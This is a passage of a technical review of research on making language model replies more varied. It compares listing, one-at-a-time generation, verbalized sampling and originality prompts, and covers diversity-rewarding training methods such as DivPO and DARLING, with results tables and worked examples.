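The comparison probably favours joint generation. The listing and one-at-a-time prompts included three example conversations chosen for their varied replies, while the prompt for independent sampling apparently had none, so some of the gain may come from the examples. The fine-tuned models needed no examples in the prompt, but they were trained on 500 varied sets. Lee and colleagues also kept the temperature at 0.7, so the results don't show how close independent sampling could get to joint generation at a higher temperature. The models are small and old, the replies are short, and there were only five raters.

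### Do "deterministic" scores cause the repetition?

Lee and colleagues suggest that separately sampled replies are similar because a model always gives the same token scores for the same text. Sampling adds randomness only after the scores are computed, so the researchers expect the replies to vary little in meaning unless the randomness is high enough to threaten coherence.

Independent replies are similar because the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few ideas. The scores are the same on every run, but that alone doesn't make replies similar. If a model gave five ideas equal probability, its scores would also be the same on every run, and five independent replies would contain 5 × (1 − 0.8^5) = 3.4 different ideas on average. Llama 2 7B's 2.33 is what a model would produce with between two and three equally common ideas. To reach 4.58 by independent sampling, it would need more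 than 20 equally common ideas.

Sato's experiments help to distinguish replies that match by chance from replies that match because of the model's probabilities. They use arithmetic sampling, which arranges the possible tokens around a circle, with more space for more likely ones, and picks tokens at evenly spaced points. Each reply has the same probabilities as in ordinary sampling, but the replies are less likely to match each other. If one token takes up 95% of the circle, though, at least two of three evenly spaced points will still land on it.

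Four small models each gave three answers to questions such as what people usually do before leaving for work. Spacing the samples evenly raised coverage of the most common human answers by only about two to four percentage points. Most of the repetition therefore seems to come from the models' probabilities. Joint generation can change these by putting earlier replies in the prompt.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence against the deterministic explanation. In its test, models listed replies to open-ended chat messages using greedy decoding, which removes chance by always picking the most likely token. Over 128 replies, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was 4.71 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 5.90 for Inkling, another open model. Independent sampling at temperature 1 gave only 2.41 and 2.54. All four figures count only replies that passed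 a quality check. Deterministic token scores can therefore produce varied replies when the text before each reply is different, as it is in a list.

Randomness still matters between lists. With ordinary sampling, the lists scored 7.62 and 10.11, because repeated requests no longer produced the same list.

### Quality, diversity and cost on maths problems

In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared the same three methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each problem has one correct answer but can have several correct solutions. The researchers aimed for five solutions with independent sampling and one-at-a-time generation, but the listing prompt didn't give a number, and the models usually stopped at two to four.

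The diversity score is the share of arithmetic steps that are distinct. For example, 9 × 2 = 18 counts as one step however the model words it. The score favours small sets, since two identical solutions score 50% and five score 20%. The last column of the table roughly corrects for this by multiplying the share by the number of solutions. The result estimates how many solutions with no steps in common would contain the same number of distinct steps.

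| Model | Method | Solutions returned | Accuracy | Different steps | Equivalent number of different solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Independent sampling | 4.23 | 91% | 34.7% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Listing | 2.81 | 90% | 64.1% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | One at a time | 4.87 | 91% | 79.8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Independent sampling | 4.90 | 94% | 31.5% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Listing | 3.58 | 92% | 57.1% | 2.0 |
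| Qwen3-14B | One at a time | 4.96 | 73% | 59.3% | 2.9 |

After this correction, listing loses most of its advantage, but one-at-a-time generation still produces at least about twice as many different steps as independent sampling. Troshin and colleagues conclude that joint generation gives more diversity at comparable quality. That holds for Qwen3-8B but not for Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy fell by 21 points when it wrote solutions one at a time. The researchers attribute some of the quality losses to answers their software couldn't read.

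They compare compute use by counting calls, not tokens. Listing needs one call, and a model that reasons before answering can reason once for the whole set. One-at-a-time generation needs five calls in sequence and reuses only the finished solutions. Independent sampling also needs five calls, but it is the fastest method if there is enough hardware to run them at the same time.

Drawing more independent samples may not produce as much variety as asking for several replies together. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) reports that independent sampling levelled off at 11 distinct solution paths, while asking for five or ten paths per call found some that independent sampling had missed.

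### Newer models

Geng and colleagues also compared listing with independent sampling on two commercial models from 2026, collecting 256 replies to each prompt. They measured diversity only among replies that scored at least 95% of the average score for independent samples on the same prompt. The table gives the Vendi score of those replies and the share of replies that met the threshold.

| Task and model | Diversity, independent | Diversity, listing | Passed, independent | Passed, listing |
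|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.84 | 7.87 | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Chat, GPT-5.5 | 1.94 | 7.19 | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Stories, Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.53 | 5.65 | 79.5% | 19.0% |
| Stories, GPT-5.5 | 5.27 | 6.63 | 82.6% | 32.4% |

For chat, listing made replies about four times as varied, while the share of acceptable replies fell by only about six percentage points. The drop was larger for open models. GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate fell from 92.4% to 76.0%.

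When Claude Opus 4.8 listed several stories in one reply, its average score fell from 15.2 to 11.8 out of 20, and the stories that passed were hardly more varied than those sampled separately. Geng and colleagues note that a model can consider many short replies in one list but far fewer long ones.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time. They chose the list length that worked best, which may explain why listing did better than in some earlier studies.

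#### Listing plans instead of stories

A model can avoid the problem with long texts by listing only the ideas and then writing each text in a separate call. When Geng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list complete story plans and used a random number to pick one for each story, diversity rose to 8.20, though with 128 stories, half as many as in the table.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested a similar method on slogans, unusual uses for everyday objects and eight-sentence stories. In a single planning call, the model proposed five broad directions, then wrote 30 texts in each. The researchers compared this with rewriting, in which the model first wrote 150 independent drafts, then replaced each one while looking at that draft and one or two others. In both methods, they also told the model to make its text stand out or differ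 from the drafts. The table shows how much each method raised the average cosine distance between texts, compared with plain independent sampling.

| Model | Rewriting | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.208 | 0.253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.128 | 0.134 |

For GPT-5.4, planning used 1.6 times as many tokens as independent sampling, and rewriting with two other drafts in view used 3.7 times as many. A developer can get about as much variety from showing the model a plan as from showing it finished texts, using less than half as many tokens. Automatic quality scores also rose with planning, though no people rated the texts. The slogan score partly measured diversity, because it rewarded slogans that avoided phrases used in the others, but the result held when Ibrahim and colleagues left the slogans out.

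#### Losses of quality

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, found a larger loss of quality with one-at-a-time generation. They averaged results from three open models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of creative tasks, including maths problems. On scales from 1 to 5, asking for a substantially different answer each time raised diversity from 1.92 to 2.81 but lowered quality from 3.72 to 3.00, the level of a competent answer. A chatbot judge gave the scores and may have been biased against unusual answers. Quality is also a stricter test than the relevance that Lee and colleagues' raters counted, because a reply can fit a conversation and still be dull or badly written.

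None of these newer studies used multi-turn conversations.

### Long lists and long sequences

Models also have trouble keeping a long series varied. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) tests whether models can produce random numbers with a given spread. Asking for 10 or 35 numbers at once generally worked better than asking for one, but the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did worse. The test stopped at 35 because models consistently skipped items in longer lists or ended them early.

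Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, found a similar limit in translation. They repeatedly asked models to "translate again for a better version", showing them the earlier translations each time. At first, this produced far fewer exact duplicates than independent sampling, but in later rounds it produced more duplicates. The translations stayed more varied, and the best ones were usually better, when the models were shown only the first translation and the latest one.

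After 30 rounds, people found the best one-at-a-time translations more fluent than the best independent ones, but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original sentence loses influence as the number of translations grows. The same could happen in a chat, where the tenth reply might differ from the other nine but be less relevant to what the user said. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, because they always asked for five replies.

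It also matters whether the instruction asks for better replies or different ones. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports on systems that tried to improve their solutions by building each new one on earlier ones. These systems found less varied solutions than independent attempts did, and the variety shrank as the search went on.

### Choosing which reply to send

A brainstorming tool can show the user all five replies, but most chatbots have to send one. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage in which another model scores the five replies and the program sends the highest-scoring one. Annotators compared all ten pairs of replies in each o2mDial set and marked the one in each pair they would prefer from a conversation partner. The researchers used these choices to fine-tune an existing preference model as the scorer. They trained another version on only the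 hardest half of the data, where the original model had scored the rejected reply higher or given both nearly the same score.

The table shows results on DailyDialog for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which wrote the sets one reply at a time. UniEval measures coherence.

| Reply sent | UniEval | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single reply | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Random pick from the set | 0.80 | 0.77 |
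| Pick by the original preference model | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Pick by the fine-tuned model | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Pick by the model trained on hard examples | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Picking a reply at random lowered coherence, while picking with the scorer trained on hard examples raised it slightly above that of an ordinary reply. Human judges preferred this scorer's choice in 50% of comparisons and the ordinary reply in 17%, with the rest tied.

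The loss from random picking is less certain than it looks. A random pick should score about as well, on average, as the set it comes from. The same model's one-at-a-time sets averaged 0.88 on the o2mDial test conversations, which also come from DailyDialog, and the paper doesn't explain why the random picks scored differently.

#### Does choosing the best reply bring sameness back?

Distinct-2 was calculated from one chosen reply per conversation, so it measures variety across conversations. The results therefore can't show whether selection keeps replies to the same conversation varied.

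Choosing the reply with the highest score will probably reduce variety across users. Suppose every run produces the five relevant ideas for the driving test, and the scorer always rates "What did you fail on?" highest. Every user will then get that question, and the effective number of ideas falls from five to one. As in preference training, a small majority among raters can become decisive, because the program always sends the top-scoring reply. Lee and colleagues noticed that many of the chosen replies asked the other person a question, which may keep a conversation going but could also become repetitive.

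Asking a chatbot to make random choices itself doesn't solve the problem of low diversity. In the *Gacha Decoding* method, the model lists options for several decisions before it writes, such as the setting of a story, and a program picks one option at random for each decision. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.8 to make the random choices itself, diversity on chat messages fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because it kept choosing options from the middle of its lists. GPT-5.5's diversity fell from 8.24 to 3.95.

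A program could instead pick one of the five replies at random, using the softmax to turn their scores into probabilities, as it does for tokens. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose four good replies score 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5, and a poor one scores −3. At temperature 1, the program would pick the good replies about 32%, 26%, 23% and 19% of the time, and the poor one about 0.2% of the time. The effective number of replies is about 4, compared with 1 if the program always sends the top-scoring reply.

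## Do prompts that ask for probabilities or unusual answers help?

Both kinds of prompt raise measured diversity. However, prompts that ask for probabilities also ask for a list of answers, and most of the gain comes from the list. It isn't clear that asking for unusual answers produces more ideas.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that asks a model for several replies and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in October 2025 to get around the typicality bias that they blame for mode collapse. Their standard prompt asks for five replies, with probabilities estimated between 0 and 1 "relative to the full distribution". In one variant the model reasons step by step first, and in another it writes the replies over several turns.

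In one paper's opening example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one every time, about a coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged". When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it wrote five different ones, none of them the mugging joke. They ranged from a pun on "latte love" at 0.18 to a line about cold brew taking a gap year at 0.07. The probabilities add up to 0.62, leaving 0.38 for jokes it didn't list.

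### Why ask for a distribution?

The argument for the method starts with a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely output, though that output still depends on the request. Suppose the base model produces one of three coffee jokes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a program picks one joke from the collapsed model's output.

| Request | Most likely output | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
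|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joke | A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three jokes | A, B, C | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Three jokes with probabilities | A (0.5), B (0.3), C (0.2) | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The program picks evenly from the plain list and uses the stated probabilities in the last row. Only the last request can reproduce the base model's distribution. If every stated probability is within 0.05 of the true one, so is each joke's chance of being picked.

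This shows that the prompt could recover the base model's variety, but not that a model will state the correct probabilities. The argument also assumes that a plain list contains each item once, although a list with repeats can represent an uneven distribution without stated probabilities. For example, a list of 20 simulated coin tosses can include 14 heads.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows GPT-4o doing this. The 2026 paper uses total variation distance to measure how far the model's lists, requested at different lengths, were from a target distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so 0 is a perfect match. A model that was supposed to pick evenly from the numbers 1 to 5 but gave only 3 and 4, equally often, would score 0.6.

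| Target | 1 item per call | 2 items | 5 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Uneven choice between two options | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Uneven choice among five options | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With 20 items, GPT-4o came close to the uneven targets as well as the even ones.

In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues counted every reply the model wrote, rather than using the stated probabilities to choose among them. Any gain therefore had to come from how the prompt changed the replies.

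### Poems, stories and jokes

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with nine or ten models per task. They generated 30 replies per prompt with each method, five at a time for the list prompts. The table shows semantic diversity, where 100 means no similarity, followed by quality out of 100, judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
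|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.2 / 59.3 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| One at a time | 14.9 / 63.0 | 26.0 / 60.3 | 57.6 / 84.2 |
| Plain listing | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| Verbalized sampling after reasoning | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list several replies with their probabilities, made replies 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from independent sampling. But asking for a list without probabilities achieved 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Adding probabilities to the list raised diversity by a further 20% for poems, 17% for stories and 6% for jokes.

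In human ratings, asking for probabilities made a larger difference. Raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories averaged 2.74 with independent sampling, 2.76 with listing and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For poems, the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, they were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so listing produced nearly all of the gain. Each average comes from only 30 pairs written by one model, and a single person rated most of the pairs. The raters didn't judge quality.

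The quality scores are less reliable because the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the models tested. It rated its own poems 9.1 points higher with verbalized sampling than without it. Average poem quality fell by 0.9 points across all nine models, and by 2.1 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet excluded, which is still a small loss for nearly twice the diversity. Some models' scores fell further, such as Llama 3.1 70B's, which dropped from 48.7 to 41.5.

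Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more. For the standard prompt on poems, this was true of the Gemini models but not the GPT models. Diversity rose by 14.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.2 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 4.6 for GPT-4.1 and 6.4 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When the models reasoned first, the larger one gained more in both families.

Raising the temperature didn't give the same result as verbalized sampling. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, verbalized sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than listing or independent sampling. The method also worked on Tulu 3, a heavily post-trained model. After DPO, its poems kept about 67% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct prompts.

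### Asking for less likely replies

The prompt can also ask only for replies with a probability below a threshold, such as 0.1. Of the five coffee jokes, only the one about cold brew would qualify, so the model would have to generate other unusual jokes. Lower thresholds generally made poems, stories and jokes more varied. Users can therefore adjust variety in plain language, even when a company has fixed the temperature.

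Asking for answers below a probability threshold works less well when there are few valid answers. If all 50 US states are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.02, so none falls below a threshold of 0.01. On such questions, Zhang and colleagues found that thresholds below 0.01 often produced empty replies. GPT-4.1 gave the widest range of correct answers at a threshold near 0.1, and the share of its answers that were correct tended to fall as the threshold dropped.

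The experiment didn't include a prompt that simply asked for less typical replies. Such a prompt might work just as well, since the model may treat "below 0.1" as a request for something unusual.

### Simulating a conversation about a donation

Zhang and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling in multi-turn conversations. They used PersuasionForGood, a collection of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a $2 payment to Save the Children. In 200 test cases, GPT-4.1 played the persuader, and a model given a description of the real participant played the person being persuaded.

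At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one to continue the conversation. In one version, the model decided how many replies to write and the program picked at random. In the other, the model wrote five and the program picked according to the probabilities the model gave them.

Two measures compared the simulated donations with the real ones. The first, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, is the largest gap, at any amount, between the shares of real and simulated people who gave that amount or less. The second is the average difference between the simulated and real donations in the same conversation. Each row of the table gives averages over nine models, except the last, which shows a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the real conversations.

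| Method | KS statistic | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Plain listing | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized sampling, random pick | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Verbalized sampling, pick by probability | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.119 | 0.608 |

Verbalized sampling made the overall range of simulated donations more realistic but barely improved predictions of how much a particular person would give. In one simulated conversation, the person offers ten cents, then decides to keep the full $2 for groceries. Real people also hesitate like this, but a simulation can include such behaviour without predicting who will show it.

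Picking a reply at random worked better than following the stated probabilities. The two versions also differed in the number of candidate replies, so the comparison doesn't prove that the probabilities were unhelpful, but it gives no sign that they helped.

The simulated person's wording also became more varied. Distinct-1 rose from 0.178 with direct replies to about 0.27 with either version of verbalized sampling, compared with 0.419 for real people. Semantic diversity rose from 0.577 to about 0.66, compared with 0.721 for real people. These scores compare the simulated person's turns within one conversation, not the candidate replies to a single message. The experiment didn't measure whether the replies fitted the conversation.

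### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

For some short answers, the probabilities a model states are reasonable estimates of how common each answer is on the web. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to name every US state with its probability, then compared those probabilities with how often each state appeared in about 900 million web documents. The KL divergence, which is lower when the match is closer, was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. It was 0.44 for an even spread over the states, which is what a plain list gives.

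The stated probabilities don't predict the model's answers. When asked directly for a state, the models kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities also don't suit every request. Someone who wants a random state probably wants each one to have a 2% chance, so a program should ignore the stated probabilities and pick from the list with equal chances.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that the comparison with web frequencies also covered countries and programming languages. It also cites related research by Xiong and colleagues on the confidence ratings models give their answers. These ratings were often too high, mostly between 80% and 100%, and were usually multiples of 5. Asking for several guesses with probabilities made the ratings more accurate.

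The probabilities a chatbot states for long replies can't be literal. If every token in a 260-token story had a probability of 0.9, the whole story would have a probability of about one in a trillion. A stated probability of 0.18 could at most describe how common that kind of story is.

The kind of number requested also seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues tried asking for a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (which is lower for more likely text), and none was clearly better overall. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on accurate probabilities, and that asking for any such rating may lead the model to draw on a wider range of replies.

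Geng and colleagues use a version of the prompt that also tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. Models may not be able to follow that instruction, since Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the middle of its own lists when told to choose at random. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to sample from the distributions they state. The mismatch, on a measure based on total variation distance, fell by a median of 0.176 on 100 targets from families of distributions that weren't in the training data.

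### Asking for something unusual

A simpler approach is to ask for one reply but request originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with the same 15 models and 12 topics as in their study of ordinary metaphors. They compared "Write a metaphor about" the topic with five other prompts:

- one that asked for a "creative" metaphor;
- one that asked for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés;
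- one that asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain;
- one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery;
- one that told the model to consider what most language models would write, then do something different.

Each model wrote 50 replies for each combination of topic and prompt. All five prompts increased embedding diversity, within each model and across all the models' replies combined. The poet prompt worked best, raising the average cosine distance across all replies from 0.341 to 0.443. The poet replies were about 26% shorter than the ordinary ones, so length doesn't explain the result.

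The prompts made each model's replies more varied, but they didn't clearly make different models less alike. For four of the five prompts, the models' average replies were slightly closer together by cosine distance, although by another measure they varied in more directions.

These prompts increased diversity more than the paraphrases Jiang and colleagues tested, which had little effect. The useful change seems to be the request for originality.

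#### More ideas or fewer clichés?

To find out whether the replies contained new ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label samples of 100 replies per topic for three of the prompts. An idea counted only if at least ten replies in a sample expressed it. The table shows the averages.

| | Ordinary prompt | Poet | Avoid the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable replies | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
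| Most common idea, share of all replies | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The most common idea became less dominant, but the rise in the effective number of ideas wasn't statistically significant. The share of replies that fitted none of the counted ideas also rose, from 0.20 to between 0.39 and 0.45.

Those unclassified replies could contain many new ideas that the method doesn't count. Suppose the ordinary prompt gives 50 river metaphors, 30 thief metaphors and 20 others that each appear only once, while a new prompt gives 30 river metaphors, 18 thief metaphors and 52 that each appear only once. The effective number of counted ideas is 1.9 in both cases, because the ratio of river to thief metaphors is the same, but a user would see far more variety with the new prompt. Unclassified replies could also be muddled or hard to label, so the result doesn't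 show whether the models produced more good ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test quality, and a startling metaphor may be a poor one. The instruction to avoid clichés could also rule out the clearest comparison. The researchers note that NoveltyBench found only a marginal benefit from a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked for novelty.

Even so, the experiment weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument that the fix has to come from training. They tested min-p sampling but not prompts like these. A company could add such a request to its system prompt so users wouldn't need to know about it, but the instruction would then also apply to questions that should always get the same answer.

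### Where is variety useful?

Functional diversity is variety that a user would find meaningful for the task. Two jokes with the same punchline are functionally the same even if they share few words. Two correct solutions to a maths problem may differ usefully in method, but their final answers should match. NoveltyBench uses a similar test to decide whether two replies count as different.

Which differences are useful depends on the request. Zhang and colleagues told human raters to compare the rhythm and imagery of poems, the plots of stories, and the set-ups and punchlines of jokes.

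| Request | What can usefully vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A joke about coffee | Set-up and punchline | The topic |
| A story about a bear | Plot, setting and characters | Having a bear in it |
| A maths problem | Method and explanation | The final answer |
| The year a building burned down | Wording | The year |
| Help with starting a forest fire | Explanation of the refusal | The refusal |

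Zhang and colleagues tested the last kind of request with 353 harmful prompts. Models refused 97.5% of the time with verbalized sampling and 98.2% with direct prompts. The refusals varied from a bare statement that the model couldn't help to a warning that starting a fire is illegal and dangerous.

They also tested factual accuracy on 300 short questions, such as what year a New York disco called Infinity burned down. With verbalized sampling, the model's top guess was right 33% of the time, compared with 31% for a direct answer. At least one of five guesses was right for 45% of questions, compared with 43% when the model answered directly five times. Asking for alternatives therefore didn't make the model's top guess less accurate.

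Choosing among those guesses for variety would make the answers much worse. If all five guesses are different years, at most one is right, so a program that picked one at random would be correct for about 9% of questions (45% divided by five). Random picking works for the coffee jokes because all five may be acceptable.

A chatbot could avoid this problem by sorting requests before it asks for variety. It could ask for different plots and settings for a story, different methods for a maths problem, with a check that they reach the same answer, and a single answer for a date. This would work only if it sorted requests correctly, and some messages contain more than one kind. For example, someone who asks for a funny poem about the causes of the First World War wants original jokes and reliable history.

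Ignoring the type of task can also make the trade-off between diversity and quality look worse than it is. Suppose a model answers the disco question ten times and gives the right year eight times. At a higher temperature, it gives the right year five times and five different wrong years. Under a general measure of diversity, the extra wrong years would count as added variety, so the drop in accuracy would look like part of a trade-off. A measure of functional diversity wouldn't count them because they are useless, so the only change would be the loss of accuracy.

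A judge that marks down unusual replies can also make the trade-off between diversity and quality look larger than it is. But some of the trade-off is real. Claude Opus 4.8's stories got worse when it wrote several in one list, and a more suitable measure of diversity wouldn't change that.

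## Can training make replies varied by default?

Training can make a model's replies more varied even when users don't ask for variety. Several methods have done this with open models of up to 70 billion parameters, often without lowering quality scores. The evidence that these more varied replies are relevant is weaker, because researchers mostly tested single prompts and seldom checked relevance directly.

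### Does the remedy have to be training?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how a finished model is used. They tested only one such change, making the Think models skip their written reasoning, and it recovered little diversity. That result supports a narrower claim they also make, that switching these models to direct answers won't restore variety. They also cite earlier work in which a higher temperature couldn't restore the lost diversity.

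However, changing the prompt can make replies more varied even when the cause of the low diversity is in the weights. The same weights give different probabilities for different prompts, which is why asking for a list made chat replies from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about four times as varied.

Jiang and colleagues also called for solutions in training, after finding a lot of repetition under min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling rule doesn't show that prompts or other rules would fail too, and that Jiang and colleagues never showed that any change to training reduces repetition. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity at all. If it doesn't, its failure is uninformative.

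Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish two readings of the call for training. The stronger reading is that nothing done after training can help. Their prompt experiments count against this, although the prompts didn't clearly add ideas. The weaker reading is that a solution should work without effort from users, but an instruction in the system prompt could also achieve that. These objections show that the case for training was unproven, but training could still work.

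### Preferring rare replies

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how DPO chooses its training pairs. DPO learns from a chosen reply, c, and a rejected one, r, by minimising:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln [p(c) ÷ ref(c)] − β × ln [p(r) ÷ ref(r)])

Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more likely, and the rejected reply less likely, than under the reference model. When developers sample the replies from a model, they commonly take the highest-scoring one as c and the lowest-scoring one as r.

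The new method, DivPO, keeps this formula. It forms a high-scoring and a low-scoring group of replies, then takes the rarest reply in the high group as c and the most common reply in the low group as r. If scores run from 0 to 10 and each group covers 30% of that range, a rare reply that scores 7.5 can be chosen ahead of a common one that scores 10. Rarity can be measured by the reply's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by another language model's rating.

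In one test, Llama 3.1 8B invented a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation 10,000 times. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The test measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of validly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

| Model | Diversity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
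| After DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| After DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Both trained versions sampled new replies during training. DivPO's diversity score is more than six times as high as DPO's. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 45.6%, but that is the gap in percentage points. The original model's diversity score is also inflated, because fewer valid outputs leave less room for repeats. It produced about 1,100 different values per attribute, compared with about 5,400 after DivPO. A reward model gave both the same average quality score, 0.141, but the format check doesn't test whether a city exists.

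The gains were smaller for stories. When the models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO's lists used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower for quality. At any quality score, DivPO was at least as varied as the alternatives, including the original model at other temperatures. The abstract describes the 74.6% as an increase in story diversity, but it applies only to the keywords. For one-paragraph stories, the same version of DivPO used 15% more distinct words than DPO and scored about 2% lower for quality. The original Llama model wrote all of those paragraphs from the keywords, so the experiment didn't test training a model to write varied stories.

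### Rewarding a reply for being different

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several replies to a prompt. Replies that earn more than the group's average become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely. DARLING changes the reward to:

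reward = quality × share of the other replies that express a different idea

A trained classifier decides whether two replies express the same idea. Suppose the model writes four equally good replies to "I failed my driving test today", and three of them are condolences.

| Reply | Quality | Share that differ | DARLING reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry about that. | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
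| Oh no, what bad luck. | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| That must be really disappointing. | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| You can take it again. | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 |

If replies were rewarded for quality alone, all four would earn 1 and the rewards would not change their probabilities. DARLING makes the fourth more likely and the condolences less likely. This effect fades as the fourth reply's idea becomes more common. In a large group with only these two ideas, and ignoring any KL penalty, the two ideas earn equal rewards when each makes up half the replies.

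Multiplying by quality protects against bad replies only up to a point. If the fourth reply had a quality of 0.2, its reward would be 0.2, which is lower than the reward for the condolences, so training would suppress it. If its quality were 0.4, its reward would be higher than theirs, even though it would be less than half as good. Training would then settle at a mix where about 29% of replies used the worse idea.

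The same arithmetic can favor wrong answers to factual questions. If three replies give the right year for an event and a fourth gives a wrong one, a quality model that doesn't detect the error will rate all four equally. DARLING would then reward the wrong reply three times as much as each correct one.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They measured diversity as the number of different replies out of ten on NoveltyBench, and quality as the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges the replies.

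| Model | Different replies | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Trained for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Trained with DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| Trained with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Trained for quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Trained with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

For the smaller model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety, since 5.49 is barely above the starting value. The larger model became clearly more varied. Both models had already been through post-training before DARLING was applied, so the results don't show how much of a base model's variety the method could preserve.

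The method also helped with competition maths. After training with DARLING, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.9% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% after training for quality only. Given 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% at least once, compared with 53.4%.

The scores can miss cases where replies become more varied but ignore part of the request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which online shop to try first for a leather wallet, and wants a single suggestion without the reasoning. The original 70B model replied "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with several lines of reasons each time.

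### Correcting for how common an answer is

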